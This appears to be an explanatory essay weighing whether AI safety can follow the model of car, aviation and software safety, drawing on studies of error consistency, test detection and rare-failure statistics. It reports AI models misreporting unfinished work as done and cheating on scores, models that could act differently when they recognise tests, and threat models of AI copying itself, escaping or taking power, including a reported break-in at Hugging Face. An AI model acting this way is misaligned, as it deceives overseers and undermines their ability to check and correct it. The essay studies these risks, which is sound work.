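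GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, because a system that wanted power would also have reason to give it. But Thorstad is right that slight misalignment doesn't establish dangerous misalignment. The history of cars and software can support the prediction that people will use an AI whose aims are somewhat wrong, but it provides no evidence that such an AI would try to take control.

### Haphazard errors and consistent ones

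If AI systems fail haphazardly, as a faulty brake does, the comparison with cars is a good one. A faulty brake has no goal, but an AI system that keeps erring in the same direction looks more like one with the wrong goal.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are by giving each model the same task at least 30 times. They divided each model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". It ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors are completely inconsistent.

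Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on tasks ranging from science questions to programming. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

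This only partly supports the comparison with ordinary products. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing during training. An average can also hide rare behaviour. An employee who makes careless mistakes every day and steals from the company once a year would look mostly incoherent by this measure.

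### Faults that stay hidden

Carlsmith points out that a capable AI might try to appear safer than it is, which planes, rockets and nuclear plants never do. Cars don't do this either, since a worn brake works no better when a mechanic is watching. An AI with aims that its developers would reject could serve those aims by behaving well in tests, if it understood that they would retrain or shelve it once they found out. Carlsmith leaves open whether real systems will do this.

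Something similar has happened in a system with no intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, he measured the organism's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then made the test harder to recognise, and they evolved to reproduce quickly only some of the time, so some passed the test.

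Some cars have also behaved differently in tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But people had written that software to cheat, and researchers could expose it by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads, whereas an AI's aims are much harder to measure.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety research worked like car safety research, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one. He compares a deceptive AI to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while his rivals failed drug tests. If researchers train an AI to be less deceptive and then catch it deceiving less often, it may have become either more honest or better at hiding its deception.

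Models can already recognise most tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model could have behaved differently in tests, but doesn't show that it did.

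Hidden faults make companies more likely to deploy misaligned AI. This isn't market tolerance of unreliability, because customers can only tolerate a fault they know about. The closest precedent is the Xbox 360 before July 2007, when buyers had no reliable figure for how often it broke.

### Failures that spread

When a bridge collapses or a plane crashes, the harm is limited and doesn't keep growing. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned AI that could copy itself and gain power would be more like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

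Software failures are a partial precedent for those of misaligned AI. In November 1988, the Morris worm copied itself to an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours. It spread without making any sophisticated decisions. The AI systems that worry Carlsmith might respond to people trying to remove them, which the worm could not do.

Developers could be more careful about failures that spread, since they and their families would be among the victims of a global catastrophe. But a company can't lose more money than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion would gain $10 billion by releasing a system, and a catastrophe would bankrupt it. Release then looks worthwhile to the company if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2%. If the release would benefit the world by $100 billion but a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the world should accept a chance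 of no more than 0.2%.

Small risks also add up across developers. If 50 developers each took an independent 0.2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. Carlsmith adds that people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory and scientific discovery, so the prospect of dying in the catastrophe would not deter everyone.

Failures that spread also leave less room to learn from mistakes. Americans made driving safer over decades in which well over a million people died on the roads, and engineers learned about metal fatigue from the wreckage of Comet airliners. Carlsmith argues that a virus able to kill almost everyone would need far better protection than a bridge or a plane, because even one escape would be too many. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories and nuclear facilities "very far from comforting." The high stakes may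 make a reckless release less likely, but they also make trial and error a much less dependable way to correct one.

### Copies that share a fault

Suppose 1,000 offices each process one form a day, and each form has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. If every office employs its own clerk, there will be about one mistake a day. If the offices instead use copies of the same AI model, they may all fail on the same input. Suppose the model fails only on a certain date format, which appears in every office on the same day, once every 1,000 days. There will then be no mistakes for nearly three years, followed by 1,000 in one day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so it would not help anyone prepare for that day.

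AI models can fail repeatedly on one particular input while usually handling similar ones correctly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models many versions of the same school maths problems, with different names and numbers. They asked each version repeatedly and counted it as failed unless most of the answers were correct. For each model, they found a problem in which more than 80% of the failures involved a single value. One model could usually work out how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, but often failed when the problem used the fraction 2/7.

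Because copies of an AI model share the same faults, AI is less like cars, whose drivers all make their own mistakes, and more like other software. A single fault in a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. Shared faults can also make testing and repair easier, since a developer who finds a fault in one copy knows that the others have it too. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer queries to measure a failure rate by concentrating on the inputs that caused failures.

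Copies of a model share its faults, so using one copy to check another is less useful. A second copy of a misaligned model may overlook the same problems as the first, or share its aims.

### Why clean tests leave room for failure

Companies that release software early and patch it later assume they will notice a serious fault in time. They can test it before release, but even a perfect result leaves a lot of uncertainty.

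Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, and let p be its true failure rate. The chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the "rule of three": if none of n patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n.

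At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300,000. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries.

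The harm from 300,000 failures depends on what the failures are. If a chatbot gives the wrong author for a novel 300,000 times, the harm is small, and users will soon report the error. A limit of 300,000 failures is almost useless if even one could be catastrophic.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Williams and colleagues tried to ensure this by taking real conversations with an earlier model, having a new model write the next reply and counting how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate they measured after release.

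Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the gap to technical differences between their simulation and the real product, which they expect they can reduce.

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare faults. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. It would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but with a billion conversations a day it would happen about 100 times daily. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures by measuring how close each test query comes to causing one. This lets a test reveal more, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box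 Language Models* (2026) finds that evaluations of this general kind lack precision for the rarest behaviour.

These calculations do not apply to a system that misbehaves only when it can tell that it is not being tested. Such a system would pass 3 billion tests as easily as 10,000. More tests give more confidence that a system is free of accidental faults, but they can reveal deliberate misbehavior only if the system cannot distinguish them from real use.

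### Misaligned AI that people already use

There is also direct evidence that people use AI that is at least mildly misaligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a blog post from April 2026, describes its author's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped the harder parts and then said it had finished. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately admitted that it had not. In another case, an AI ran a script to set up some new computers, saw error messages and reported that the job was done.

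Opus 4.6 cheated more often, although the author had also started giving it harder work. On some kinds of very difficult tasks, it cheated well over half the time. In one project, several AIs tried to improve the same score, and one did so by blatantly cheating. The AI that combined their work did not clearly mention this until the author asked. Separate copies that reviewed the work caught many problems, but misleading reports persuaded some of them that the work was better than it was. The author would call a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest."

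This behaviour is like that of an employee who leaves half of a presentation unfinished and hides the gaps, a case that Carlsmith's distinction between a bad presentation and theft does not quite cover. The author suspects that training rewarded work that looked good to the grader, and sees no sign of a coherent plan or deliberate sabotage. In some cases the AI may just have made a mistake. But if even part of the diagnosis is right, people have already deployed misaligned AI. In the same month, most programmers in Stack Overflow's survey were using agents.

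One objection is that these faults reveal little about dangerous systems, because they are mild and visible and developers are reducing them. Much of this is fair. Unfinished code is far less serious than an attempt to take power. The post's author also uses AI unusually, leaving it to work alone for long periods on tasks at the limit of its ability, so most users probably see fewer of these problems. The author estimates a 70% chance that developers will greatly reduce this behaviour within a year, and a 45% chance that they will almost eliminate it.

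The claim that the faults are visible is less convincing, because they were most common in work that is hard to check. Customers will complain about an agent that stops halfway through a program, but they may never find out that an agent's research report rests on a bad experiment. The author therefore doubts that commercial pressure alone will solve the problem in such work.

Carlsmith also warns that a repair may remove only the misbehaviour that people can see. For example, if a developer penalises an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that people would detect. He expects more capable systems to misbehave less often where people can catch them, whether or not their aims have improved.

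Taken too far, this argument would make it impossible to reassure anyone, since both frequent and rare misbehaviour would count as bad signs. A decline in visible faults should still be somewhat reassuring, because an aligned system would show few, while a misaligned one might show few or many. But the decline becomes weaker evidence as systems get better at predicting what their developers will notice.

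### Refining AI step by step

LeCun expects developers to make AI safe as engineers made airliners safe, through long refinement. Under a similar approach to regulation, a developer builds a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group, gives two reasons why this approach is not enough for advanced AI.

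Nobody can yet reliably judge from tests how a finished AI system will behave after release. Korzekwa describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that the people rating it thought it had succeeded. Another program seemed remarkably good at classifying images, but had only learned to measure how long each image took to load. The images came from two databases, and one was slower than the other.

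His other reason is that AI can do harm before its release. A faulty brake line endangers the public only when the car is on the road, but an AI in development might break out through the internet or manipulate the people who work on it. OpenAI has since had an accident of this kind, when its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and rules that apply only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

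Korzekwa's examples of misleading tests involve simple programs, and their developers discovered the tricks. This partly supports LeCun, because it shows people finding faults and learning from them. But no one could give any other kind of example, because the literature can't include tricks that no one has discovered. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for other products may be useful alongside other measures, especially early on.

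LeCun and Korzekwa would both want developers to test AI and fix the problems they find. Their approaches differ most for a system that has passed every test. Aviation engineers can put a plane into service at that point and learn from its first failures, because they can still ground the rest of the fleet after a crash. This would work for AI too if dangerous systems first failed in small ways that people noticed and could still correct. Carlsmith thinks early systems may well fail in this way, but doubts that everyone would act on the warnings. He notes that emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.
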